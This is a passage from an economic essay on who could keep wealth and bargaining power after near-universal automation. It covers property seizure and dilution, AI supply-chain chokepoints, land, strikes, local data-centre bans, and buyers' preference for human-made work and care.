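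Each government followed legal procedure, using a vote in Congress, a registration deadline or a tax bill. Legal title gave the owners little protection because the state that recognized it could also change the rules around it. Fear of driving away investors usually deters governments from doing this, but that fear would weaken if a government already controlled enough machines to do without investors.

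### Dilution and poor management

Owners can also lose wealth and control to the people who run their assets. Suppose a firm is worth 1,000 and has 100 shares, each worth 10. Its managers issue 100 new shares to themselves at 2 each. The firm is now worth 1,200 but has 200 shares, so each is worth 6. The outside owners still hold their 100 shares, but those shares have lost 40 per cent of their value and half their voting power.

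Yukos's own owners did something similar before the state turned on them. In the late 1990s, Yukos subsidiaries issued large numbers of new shares to offshore firms, shrinking the stakes of minority investors such as the American Kenneth Dart. Dart was rich enough to fight back, but a small saver might never have noticed.

Courts in rich countries usually block share issues as crude as these, but they allow high fees. A fund that charges 1 per cent a year leaves a saver with about a third less after 40 years than a fund with no fees. Millidge says pension savings pass through a long chain of intermediaries, each of whom takes a fee. Better software could lower these costs, but it could also help managers hide them, since savers would find a firm run by machines even harder to understand.

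### Falling behind faster savers

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes some writers' argument that inequality would freeze after automation, because everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and all existing fortunes would grow at the same rate. This conclusion follows only if people also spend the same fraction of their wealth.

Suppose automation raises returns to 20 per cent a year and a household needs $15,000 a year to live on. If it starts with $100,000, it earns $20,000 in the first year, reinvests $5,000 and has about $1 million after 20 years. A billionaire who starts with $10 billion and spends $10 million a year has about $380 billion by then. The household is ten times richer, but the billionaire is 38 times richer, so the household's wealth has fallen by almost three-quarters relative to the billionaire's.

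A slightly poorer household fares much worse. If it starts with $70,000, it earns only $14,000 in the first year and has to sell some of its investments to cover the rest of its spending. Its income then shrinks each year, and the money runs out in the fifteenth. This happens because the household started below $75,000, the amount at which a 20 per cent return covers its spending, and not because anyone robbed or cheated it. It would then have to live on public payments.

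### What has protected owners

Courts have sometimes stopped a government from taking property. In 1952 President Truman took over most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so, and he returned the mills. The ruling worked because Truman obeyed it. A ruler with obedient machines to enforce his orders might ignore such a ruling.

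Owners with a legal presence abroad have more options. Yukos's main shareholders held their stakes through companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, so they could bring a claim under an international energy treaty. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded them about $50 billion. Russia refused to pay, but the shareholders can pursue its assets in other countries. The Spanish oil company Repsol did better. Argentina took 51 per cent of its subsidiary YPF in 2012, and two years later Repsol accepted a settlement of about $5 billion in government bonds. Argentina's own pension savers could not bring a claim under a foreign treaty.

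Small owners can be protected by being numerous and able to vote. In March 2013 Cyprus needed an international rescue for its banks, and the first plan would have taken 6.75 per cent of bank deposits below €100,000 and 9.9 per cent of those above. After public protests, no member of parliament voted for it. The final deal spared deposits below €100,000, but the Bank of Cyprus converted 47.5 per cent of the uninsured money above that limit into its own shares. Many of the large depositors were foreigners, who could not vote in Cyprus.

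### Which owners are most exposed

Large owners face a greater risk of a seizure aimed at them personally, especially if they are visible and fall out with the ruler, as Khodorkovsky did. But they can hire lawyers, hold assets in several countries and watch their managers closely. Small owners cannot afford much of this, so they are more exposed to dilution and high fees. They are also more likely to fall behind or run out of money, because living costs take more of their income.

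Small owners are safer from seizure only while they can punish a government for it. Cypriot savers could easily see what they would lose, and they forced their parliament to retreat. Argentine and Hungarian savers were promised a state pension, which made the loss harder to see, and their money was held in a few funds, so a single law could seize it. Using votes to protect property would also help only part of the population, since 60 per cent of US households receive almost no income from property, according to the Stone Center (2025).

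If elections came to matter less, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, small owners would lose their main defence. People without political power can lose access to land even under secure property law, as happened when Parliament enclosed about a fifth of England, mostly in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Landowners dominated Parliament, and many poor villagers who had grazed animals or gathered fuel on common land had no vote and received nothing when it became private.

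Small, dispersed holders would therefore probably be the group most at risk of losing their property once machines do almost all work. Large owners who stay close to the ruler may keep theirs for a long time, but that would be because of their influence over him, which most shareholders do not have.

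## Owners of land, energy, data centres and chip plants

Machines that could do almost any job would still need electricity, chips and land, so the owners of these things might keep leverage after most workers had lost theirs. Someone who owns the only factory for an essential part can stop production by closing it, whereas production continues when a shareholder sells their shares.

### Why scarcity pays

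A scarcity rent is the income an owner earns, beyond the cost of supply, because something is scarce. Suppose a robot factory takes in 100 a year, needs 30 to cover its robots and building, and uses one megawatt of power. The region's power stations can supply 1,000 megawatts at a cost of 10 per megawatt. While the region has only 600 factories, some power goes unsold, so the price stays close to 10. Once investors have enough robots for 1,500 factories, they bid against one another until the price reaches 70, the most a factory can pay and still cover its other costs. The power stations now earn a rent of 60 on each megawatt. The robots' owners only break even, and a worker who offers to help earns nothing, because the region is short of power and already has plenty of workers.

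The rent lasts only while nobody can add to the supply. If anyone can build a power station that covers its costs at a price of 25, the price will drift down towards 25 as new stations open. Rent on land in a particular place can last because nobody can make more of it.

Owners who collect rent also have less leverage than their income suggests. A landowner with one field among ten thousand similar ones collects the going rent, but her tenant can move next door if she asks for more. She has leverage only if enough other landowners also refuse to rent out their fields.

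### How long a buyer can wait

In a hold-up, a supplier demands better terms from a buyer who cannot switch quickly to somebody else. The threat is worth what the buyer would lose before a substitute is ready:

threat = d × (T − S), or zero if S is larger than T

Here d is the buyer's loss for each day without the input, T is the number of days needed to replace the supplier, and S is the number of days the buyer's stock would last.

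Suppose a chip plant buys a special gas from one firm. It would lose $10 million a day without the gas, it has 30 days' supply in its tanks, and it needs 120 days to test and approve another supplier. If the firm stops deliveries, the plant stands idle for 90 days and loses $900 million, so the firm can demand anything up to that amount. If AI cuts the time needed to replace the supplier to 40 days, the plant is idle for only ten days and loses $100 million. Replacement is three times faster, but the loss falls to a ninth because the stock covers most of the shorter wait. With 40 days' supply, the plant would lose nothing.

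Carrying out a threat to withhold supplies also tends to weaken it. In April 2025 China's government began to require export licences for several rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors. Chinese firms refine about 90 per cent of the world's supply, and some carmakers ran short within weeks. That summer the US government lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China as part of a deal to restore deliveries. It also began to pay for mines and magnet plants at home, which would make a second threat less effective.

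### The AI supply chain in late 2026

The tightest bottleneck in the supply chain is lithography, the printing of patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that advanced chips require. One of its newest costs about $400 million and takes more than a year to deliver, according to Mint's *AI’s Biggest Boom Set To Face Major Reality Check?*. Customers have already booked all of ASML's capacity for 2027, according to the Russian trade outlet CNews in *Главная микроэлектронная компания мира расписалась в беспомощности. Литографов на всех не хватит* (2026). ASML planned to ship about 65 EUV machines in 2026 and to expand capacity by 30 per cent in each of the next two years. If EUV output grew at that rate, it would reach about 110 machines in 2028, which ASML's chief executive expects to be too few.

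Governments decide where these machines go. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that the US Congress was considering the Match Act, which would let US officials restrict foreign machines that contain American parts. The restrictions could cover the repair of machines already in China. The EU's trade commissioner objected that allies should agree on controls instead of imposing them on one another. ASML is based in Europe but has few customers there, and it had sold nothing in the region in 2026, according to DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*.

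Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly nine in ten of the most advanced chips, with Samsung and Intel well behind. TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so replacing its Taiwanese plants would take even TSMC more than four years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, because states that secured uranium could limit who else built nuclear weapons. It calls for the United States to make its own AI chips in case a conflict over Taiwan cuts off supply. Taiwan's government has legal authority over the plants, but the US government has been able to restrict sales of AI chips to China since 2022, largely because American firms design the chips.

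Advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which stores data beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Any of them would need years to build enough plants to replace another's output.

Data centres are easier to replace. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out around 60 per cent of the world's cloud computing, but smaller firms offer it too. When Amazon cut off Parler, a social network, in January 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol, Parler took about five weeks to return, which was long enough to do serious damage. A customer that needed hundreds of thousands of AI chips would struggle to find them elsewhere in that time.

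Many firms sell electricity, but a single state-regulated operator usually decides who may connect to the grid. The Labour MP Byrne (2026) reports in *A Piece of the Machine* that 315 data-centre projects in Britain had applied for a connection by July 2026, and that the operator had offered Microsoft a date of 2033. Queues overstate the shortage, however. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports requests for 474 gigawatts in Texas, more than five times the highest demand the state's grid has ever met. The state's chief utility regulator doubts that much of this demand will arrive. Some developers avoid the queue by building their own gas-fired plants, but three firms make most of the large turbines for such plants.

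| Input | Suppliers in late 2026 | Rough time to replace one | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1 | ten years or more | Dutch and US governments |
| Most advanced chips | 1, with two well behind | four years or more | Taiwanese and US governments |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | two to four years | the firms, within limits set by governments |
| Cloud data centres | 3 large, many small | weeks to move a small customer, a year or two to build | the firms |
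| Grid connection | 1 in each region | one to seven years | grid operator and its regulator |
| Sites | thousands | months | local and state governments |

An input that takes a long time to replace doesn't always give its owner a strong threat, because buyers can last longer without some inputs than others. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip plants would keep printing with the ones they have, and at first would only be unable to expand. If chip plants closed, existing data centres would keep running while their chips aged. But a data centre without grid power has batteries for minutes and diesel for perhaps a day or two. Texas law provides for such cutoffs by requiring large new users to accept disconnection in an emergency.

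Few people hold this power. ASML's shareholders include millions of savers, but none of them can stop a delivery. A handful of executives make that decision, under the authority of ministers.

### Land

An automated economy would need land for data centres, factories, mines and, above all, energy. Solar farms take up roughly seven acres per megawatt of peak capacity and produce about a quarter of that peak on average, so running a one-gigawatt data centre on solar power would take about 28,000 acres. At about $1,000 an acre, the price of Montana pasture, the land would cost $28 million. The data centre would cost tens of billions of dollars, so the owner of the pasture could double the price without changing the decision to build.

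Trammell and Patel report that owners of natural resources, including land, receive only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and the share shows few signs of growing. They expect it to approach 100 per cent only when the economy nears the limits of technology and has filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. Until then, builders can usually find other empty land.

Countries with the right resources might do better than their neighbours. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But foreigners own much of the developing world's resource wealth, including about half of South Africa's. Even if the poorest countries owned all the natural resources on Earth, their share of world income would still be about 5 per cent for a long time.

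Homeowners' land is less useful. If a family cleared a fifth of an acre and filled it with solar panels, the panels would average about 7 kilowatts. At $40 a megawatt-hour, they would bring in about $2,500 a year, before paying for the panels or somewhere else to live. The plot is worth far more as a home, but much of that value comes from the house itself or from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. The very rich might bid for the world's most beautiful beach but have no use for a million ordinary houses around Kansas City.

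Building work can raise local property prices for a while. According to Kern, rents are up by nearly 50 per cent in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle is developing a huge AI campus. Estimates of the staff needed to run the campus range from about 100 to 1,000, so landlords may find fewer tenants once the builders leave.

### Workers who can stop the flow

People may be able to close a chokepoint without owning any of it. Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal gave workers this power in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Miners worked underground, out of their managers' sight, and the coal that supplied nearly all of an industrial city's energy travelled along a few railway lines and canals. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could cut it off together, and they used the threat to win the vote, pensions and the right to organize. Oil needed fewer workers, who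 stayed above ground under closer supervision. Pumps and pipelines replaced much of the labour of moving it, and a tanker could change course if dockers struck at one port.

Mitchell's contrast between coal and oil has large exceptions. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in late 1978 cut output by about three-quarters and helped to bring down the Shah, which suggests that a few workers can have leverage if a state depends on one product. Data centres look more like oil than coal. Britain had more than a million coal miners in 1920, whereas a campus like the one in Abilene may need a few hundred people, and its owner can often move computing to another site.

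Ports still depend on large numbers of workers. In October 2024 about 45,000 US dockworkers closed East and Gulf coast ports for three days and won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years. The union and employers settled the harder question of automation in January 2025. Employers may add semi-automated cranes but must hire workers alongside them, and they may not bring in equipment that runs without people. The dockworkers used the leverage they have now to delay machines that would remove it. But the contract runs out in 2030, and they will have to win the same terms again while automated ports elsewhere improve.

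The largest recent test of leverage in the AI supply chain was at Samsung, the world's biggest memory maker. Its main union wanted 15 per cent of operating profit for bonuses and management offered 10 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *Samsung and labor union to meet in 'last chance' to avert strike*. Tens of thousands of workers prepared to strike for 18 days from 21 May 2026. South Korea's prime minister said each day the chip factory was shut would cost up to 1 trillion won ($668 million).

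At that rate, a full shutdown would have cost as much as 18 trillion won. At an annual profit of 200 trillion won, the union's demand would have cost 10 trillion won a year more than the company's offer, so accepting it would have cost less than the strike for one year but more over ten. Mediafax's *Coreea de Sud încearcă să evite o grevă la Samsung* reports that the prime minister also warned that a short stoppage could idle the lines for months and do up to 100 trillion won of damage. On that estimate, even ten years of the union's terms might have been worth accepting.

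The strike threat may have been much weaker than it seemed. A market analyst quoted in AFP's *Union calls strike at South Korea chip giant Samsung Electronics* (2026) said Samsung's plants were so automated that memory output would stay at full capacity. A court also ordered the unions to keep safety and product-protection work at normal levels or pay fines, and the labour minister could have banned any strike for 30 days, according to Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026).

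Samsung Electronics and its union settled about an hour before the walkout, so nobody learned which estimate was right. Samsung agreed to put 12 per cent of its chip profits into bonuses for ten years if profits stay above certain levels, according to International Business Times Australia's *Samsung Electronics Union Delays Strike After Tentative Deal*. A separate five-day strike at the drug maker Samsung Biologics disrupted 23 batches and had a measured cost of about 150 billion won in sales, according to 전 (2026), *닷새만에 1500억 손실"⋯2차 파업 가져올 피해는 '예측 불가'*. In October a court limited strikes at the main production steps, and the Biologics union postponed its next strike.

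SK Hynix workers won 10 per cent of operating profit, worth roughly 700 million won for each of about 35,000 staff on the company's forecast for the year (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*). In the final agreement, they took half of it in company shares. A worker who later lost her job to a machine would lose her bonuses but could keep the shares, so she would have turned temporary bargaining power into a more lasting stake in the company.

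The workers who gained shared little with their colleagues. Samsung's employees had been able to strike together, but they fell out over how to divide the gains. About 18,000 people left the company's main union over a deal that paid chip staff up to 100 times as much as smartphone staff, and the union lost its majority, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026).

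People outside the AI industry can also slow it down. In June 2026 a strike by ready-mix concrete drivers reportedly stalled construction of Samsung and SK Hynix plants (Chen 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). Robots that drive lorries and pour concrete would remove this threat, so it lasts only while the AI industry relies on human workers to build its plants.

### Towns that say no

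Residents and voters can refuse a data centre without owning the land under it. A town's leverage depends on how much better its site is than the developer's next-best option. If a developer would save $50 million by building in one town instead of its neighbour, the town can ask for up to $50 million in taxes or other commitments. If the two sites are equally good, it can ask for almost nothing unless the neighbour refuses too.

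Many towns have begun to refuse data centres at the same time. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that more than 500 US jurisdictions had passed moratoriums or bans before the elections of November 2026, and that voters then approved 40 of 41 further restrictions on the ballot. Rosebud Consulting counted 44, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), and found that only Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand residents, voted in favour of data centres. A developer may need only one willing town, so even one is a serious problem for the others.

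A whole state is harder to avoid. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to join the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The order stopped new connections, and in September he told state agencies to stop issuing permits as well. Within days, according to campaign groups that Kern cites, the environmental regulator issued preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant for data centres. The governor's office replied that it had approved no permits. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before the audit reports were due, and its first new permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

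The pause therefore had little direct effect on the industry, but voters made supporting it riskier for politicians. Abbott, who had once promoted Texas as the centre of AI development, lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community and 23 per cent called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress. Voters cared more about the economy and high prices, so the poll cannot show that data centres decided the result in Texas.

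Towns that agree to a data centre gain a different kind of leverage. Before a foreign company digs a mine, it can threaten to go elsewhere, but it cannot move the finished mine, so the host government can then raise its taxes. The economist Raymond Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A finished data centre cannot be moved either, but its chips are out of date within a few years, and a company that dislikes its new tax bill can then install the next generation in another state.

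Opposition to data centres is the most widely shared leverage at these chokepoints, because any voter can use it. It needs no scarce skill, and machines cannot refuse on people's behalf. But it works only while officials obey voters and firms have few other places to build. Trammell and Patel point out that new technology might let machines operate in international waters or in space, where no town or country could refuse them.

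### How AI would shorten the wait

AI would weaken most chokepoints by reducing the time it takes to replace a supplier, but the effect is smaller when part of the work is physical. ASML began its own EUV programme in the late 1990s, building on research from the 1980s, and needed about 20 years to reach mass production in 2019. Suppose half of that time went on thinking and half on building and testing. If AI made the thinking ten times faster and robots made the rest twice as fast, a newcomer would still need six years, one for thinking and five for building and testing. China may need less time than that, because its engineers reportedly had a prototype EUV machine running in 2025, though they had not made working chips on it.

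Chip and memory plants would probably lose their leverage sooner. Other firms already know most of what is needed, and robots that build day and night could shorten the years of construction. A newcomer would still need ASML's machines, and the AI systems designing substitutes would run on chips printed with those machines. ASML and the governments that control its exports therefore have most of their leverage early, before customers have much reason to think they can do without its machines. They could use it then to ask for lasting control rights or binding treaties, but so far ASML has mostly sold as many machines as it can make.

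Electricity supply is the easiest to expand, since solar panels and batteries are made in factories and take only months to install. Workers at chokepoints would lose their leverage in stages as machines took over repairs, deliveries and construction. Land would become scarce last, and its price would rise too late to help most people who had sold it to pay their bills.

Faster engineering does not speed up permits. A government can refuse a grid connection, a building site or an export licence because it has authority over its territory, and no supplier can offer a substitute for that authority. The refusal holds as long as the police and courts will enforce it against a company that builds anyway.

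## Work for which buyers want a human

Few people own a chip plant or a power station, but many do work that a customer might prefer to buy from a person. In human-preferred work, buyers pay more because a person does it, even when a machine could. This preference may let a wedding pianist and a priest at a deathbed keep their jobs. If enough buyers share it, wages could survive near-universal automation. But a wage alone would not give these workers leverage, which depends on who their buyers are and what those buyers would lose if the work stopped.

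### Why spending might move towards people

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas argues that automation would push spending towards such work. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers farmed, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things, and workers moved into factories and then into services. Imas expects AI to make most goods cheaper in the same way, and people to spend the savings on things whose value depends on who provides them, such as nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality, live performance and craft. He calls this the relational sector.

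The argument depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for something grows when income grows by 1 per cent. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 10 on human services. If its income rises tenfold and the elasticity is 1.5, it will spend about 316 of its 1,000 on them, or 32 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.8, it will spend about 63, or 6 per cent, so the share falls even though the household buys six times as much.

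Imas thinks the elasticity is high because many people want things that others cannot have, and getting richer does not satisfy that desire. In an experiment he ran with Kristof Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of others would not be able to get it. He also notes that the richest fifth of US households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in 2022, and that the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

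For historical evidence, Imas relies on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), which studied 39 countries since the Second World War. He reports that rising incomes explain over 75 per cent of the movement between sectors, and changes in prices only about a quarter. A 2020 manuscript by Comin and colleagues puts the share explained by income at over 73 per cent, but this is a share of the movement of workers that their model predicts, not the actual movement.

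That is good evidence that richer people buy different things, but weaker evidence that they want human attention. Comin and colleagues divided the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services, and services include banking and phone contracts as well as nursing. Until recently, only people could provide many of these services, so the data don't show whether customers wanted a person or had no alternative.

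Trammell raised another objection in a comment under Imas's essay. The rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers' share of spending is still close to zero. Trammell attributes this to people also inventing new things to buy, and he expects AI to speed up that invention. If he is right, the habits of today's billionaires are weak evidence of what everyone would buy at the same level of wealth.

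Imas anticipated part of this. He argues that craftsmen lost to factories because most households were too poor to turn down a cheap machine-made shirt, and that this could change once basic goods cost very little. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall and argues only that it will not fall to zero, at least in rich countries.

### What buyers do when they have to pay

People rate creative work lower when they think a machine made it. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* describes 16 experiments in which readers consistently marked down poetry and fiction labelled as AI-made. According to Columbia Business School, participants in one exercise valued AI-labelled art 62 per cent less than art they believed a person had made, but they considered the human work more valuable only when they saw it next to AI-labelled work.

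Graelin Mandel and Imas had people bid real money for physical art prints, and varied how much AI they said was used to make the prints. Describing a print as the only copy, rather than one of many, raised bids by 44 per cent for human-made art but by only 21 per cent for AI-generated art. Imas attributes the gap to buyers' belief that a machine could always produce the image again, whatever the seller promises. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, add that even slight AI involvement lowered bids a lot in this research, as if it had contaminated the print.

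*The Creativity of AI*, however, describes an experiment in which bidders offered more for AI-generated landscapes than for the commissioned watercolours that researchers had used to prompt the AI.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether people who say they prefer human writing will pay more for it. They gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of the readers believed Brown had written it, and the other half learned that ChatGPT had. They stopped the story midway and asked each reader how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

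Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, and both groups were willing to do about the same amount of typing. Although 36.6 per cent of participants said they would pay more for a human's writing, the label made no significant difference to what these people offered either. Someone halfway through a story may want the ending regardless of who wrote it, so the result may not apply to a reader choosing a book in a shop.

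Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market in which people and AI designed competing computer games. Participants improved a basic game by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For the rival games, another AI model sent the same agent one set of instructions and could not test or revise the result. Buyers then stated the most they would pay to play an improved game for at least a minute instead of the basic one. The three studies included 1,025 people in total. In the first, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for human-designed ones. Buyers also offered less for games by 180 creative professionals than for the AI's.

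Across the studies, buyers who did not know who had designed each game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the humans', and buyers who knew offered 6.0 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. Before they saw the AI's ideas, amateur designers predicted that their games would beat the AI's by 9 cents, and professionals predicted 17 cents.

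However, buyers in this market could not choose a game made without AI, because the human designers also used the coding agent. If a little AI puts buyers off almost as much as a lot, the experiment could not detect a preference for purely human work. The games were also digital files made by strangers and played for about a minute.

Buyers may therefore pay extra for a rare object or a particular person's work, but not for human labour as such. That would protect a potter or a famous singer much better than the average illustrator or game designer.

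### Care

Machines may learn to wash and lift patients as a nurse does, but the nurse also chooses to pay attention to them. McGurk and Khachaturov argue that patients value this attention because it comes from someone who could have withheld it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults which tasks they would hand to AI. They were more willing to automate travel and communication than mental health, physical health or professional work.

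Experiments on emotional support had similar results. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which AI wrote replies to the troubles of 6,282 people. People found the replies more caring when they believed a person had sent them. They may still accept a machine when no person is available. In a Dartmouth trial of the chatbot Therabot published in 2025, symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression, and users reported a bond with it comparable to what patients feel with human therapists. But the researchers compared Therabot with a waiting list, not a therapist.

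Robots are much further behind in physical care. In 2025 Waseda University in Tokyo demonstrated AIREC, a humanoid robot that could roll a man onto his side. Its developers expected care homes to start using it around 2030, at a price of at least 10 million yen ($67,000). Carers' jobs are safe for now mainly because robots are clumsy and expensive, so the survival of those jobs is little evidence of what patients would choose if robots were good.

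Customers often choose robots for jobs that robots already do well. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Robot?*, analysed 241,517 parcel deliveries at 32 Chinese universities where customers could pay for a human courier or a robot. Robots made 57 per cent of the deliveries. Customers were more likely to choose a robot when the parcel contained something embarrassing, such as condoms or lingerie. Some patients may also prefer a robot's help with washing for the same reason.

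### Live performance and sport

Concert audiences pay to be in the same room as the performer, which gives live musicians a protection against replacement by machines that recorded music lacks. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a third of new uploads, though they drew only about 0.5 per cent of listening. In a survey Deezer commissioned of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97 per cent could not tell AI tracks from human ones. A band called the Velvet Sundown gained over a million monthly listeners on Spotify in mid-2025 before its makers admitted using AI.

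Some concertgoers will accept a digital singer in place of a live one. The London show ABBA Voyage, which features digital doubles of the Swedish pop group, had drawn more than two million people by the end of 2024. But a live band accompanies the doubles, and many of the fans already loved the real singers, so an invented star might not sell as many tickets.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any grandmaster. Yet Chess.com passed 200 million registered members in 2025, and human tournaments attract far more interest than matches between programs. Spectators want to see how people cope with pressure and the risk of losing. Officials at major tournaments scan players for hidden devices to make sure the moves are the players' own.

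The same preference does not protect everyone who works in sport. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system, ending a 147-year tradition. Spectators come to watch the players, and very few people play well enough for others to pay to watch them.

### Craft and ministry

Handmade goods appeal to buyers partly because of the effort behind them. According to *Struggle Premium* (2026), people judge creative work to be more authentic and valuable when they can see how it was made. Openness about the process also recovered some of the value that AI-generated work loses, but human work kept a strong premium.

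Swiss mechanical watchmaking survived competition from a better technology. From the 1970s, cheap quartz watches kept better time than mechanical ones, and employment in the Swiss industry fell from about 90,000 to about 30,000 in the 1980s. Swiss firms then sold mechanical watches as luxuries, and the industry now employs more than 60,000 people. The recovery depended on wealthy customers, and machines still make most of the parts.

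In ministry, a human preacher strengthens worshippers' belief. *Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment* (Jackson and colleagues, 2023) compared human and robot preachers at a Buddhist temple in Japan and a Taoist temple in Singapore. Worshippers found the robots and the temples that used them less credible, and showed less religious commitment after hearing a robot preach.

Private devotion seems easier to automate. People had downloaded the app Bible Chat more than 30 million times by September 2025. In 2024 a church in Lucerne let visitors talk to an AI Jesus, and about two-thirds of those who gave feedback described a spiritual experience. But when the American group Catholic Answers launched an AI priest called Father Justin that year, it dropped the priestly title within days because of complaints. The Catholic Church lets only ordained men hear confession, and a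 worshipper can check with the diocese that a priest is genuine. This rule protects priests from competition as long as the Church and its members uphold it, even without the state backing that doctors' and lawyers' licences have.

### Proving that a person did the work

Any premium for human work gives sellers a reason to fake it. With the human print at 144 and the AI print at 121, a dishonest seller gains 23 by passing off the AI print as human. An honest artist can afford to prove a print is human-made only if the proof costs less than 23, and punishment deters cheats only if the expected penalty is more than 23.

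Buyers cannot rely on their own judgement to tell human work from AI work. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked how likely it was that a person had designed each game, buyers gave an average of 59.3 per cent for the AI's games and 58.2 per cent for human ones. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who love an AI-generated picture tend to assume that a person made it. Without labels, AI-generated work could therefore earn some of the premium that buyers pay for human work.

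The surest way to check that a person did the work is to watch them do it or to know them already, which is easy with a nurse or a local potter. McGurk and Khachaturov expect rich buyers to rely on personal contact at first, and certification bodies to take over once imitations improve. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025, but the mark relies largely on the writer's word. The technical standard Content Credentials attaches a signed record of edits and AI use to a file, but McGurk and Khachaturov point out that the record cannot show whether a person's judgement shaped the result. The EU's AI Act requires AI providers to put machine-readable marks in synthetic images, but according to Art Basel, galleries do not have to label every work made with AI.

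Proof of human work could also harm the workers it is meant to help. Employers could use it as an excuse to monitor carers all day. A platform that controls the certificates could keep much of the premium, and workers who switched platforms could lose their record. McGurk and Khachaturov worry most about care workers, many of whom are women, migrants or poorly paid, and who could least afford certification.

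### Who would pay

Today a nurse pays a barber out of her wages, and the barber pays for nursing through taxes or insurance. If the only paid jobs left were those for which buyers want a human, workers could still serve one another, but they would also buy food, housing and energy from the owners of machines. Unless money came back from those owners, workers could not keep paying one another.

Suppose owners receive 80 a year, everyone spends a fifth of their income on human services, and those services have no costs except wages. Total wages W are then:

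W = 0.2 × (80 + W)

Solving this gives W = 20, of which owners pay 16 and workers pay one another 4. If owners halve the fraction they spend on human services, wages fall to 10, even though workers have not changed their own spending habits. If owners stop buying these services, wages fall to zero.

McGurk and Khachaturov likewise expect the strongest demand to come from rich buyers and institutions that need an accountable person, while most people could not afford the premium. A government could also tax owners and spend the money on human teachers and carers. Their wages, much like the public payments to other displaced people, would then depend on the government's willingness to keep paying.

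Competition would also hold wages down. Suppose rich households want 100,000 human carers and cooks, and two million people apply. The households prefer people to robots, but with 20 applicants for each job, pay could fall until the work was barely worth taking. Only people whom buyers specifically want, such as a famous singer or a doctor who has treated a family for years, would avoid this competition.

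### What a strike would cost those in power

Carers can have great leverage while parents and relatives have jobs. On 24 October 1975, about 90 per cent of Iceland's women refused to do paid work, housework or childcare for a day. Schools and nurseries closed or cut their services, and many fathers had to take their children to work. Parliament passed a law on equal rights the following year.

The same strike would do much less damage after near-universal automation. Children and patients would miss their carers, but factories and data centres would keep running. Patients would lose only the part of a human nurse's care that a robot couldn't provide. The strike would hurt the government only if patients could punish ministers for it, so the nurses' leverage would depend on other people's votes.

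Performers have won concessions by withdrawing their work. Hollywood actors struck for 118 days in 2023 and won rules that require studios to get consent and pay for digital copies of performers. The studios needed actors to make films they could sell. But a government whose revenue came from machines could wait out a theatre strike more easily than a power cut.

An individual carer can gain leverage by becoming personally important to a ruler. Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian mystic, gained influence at the Russian court because Empress Alexandra believed he could help her son, who had haemophilia. His influence depended on her trust, and other healers in Russia gained no power from it. Noblemen who resented him murdered him in December 1916.

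### A return to patronage

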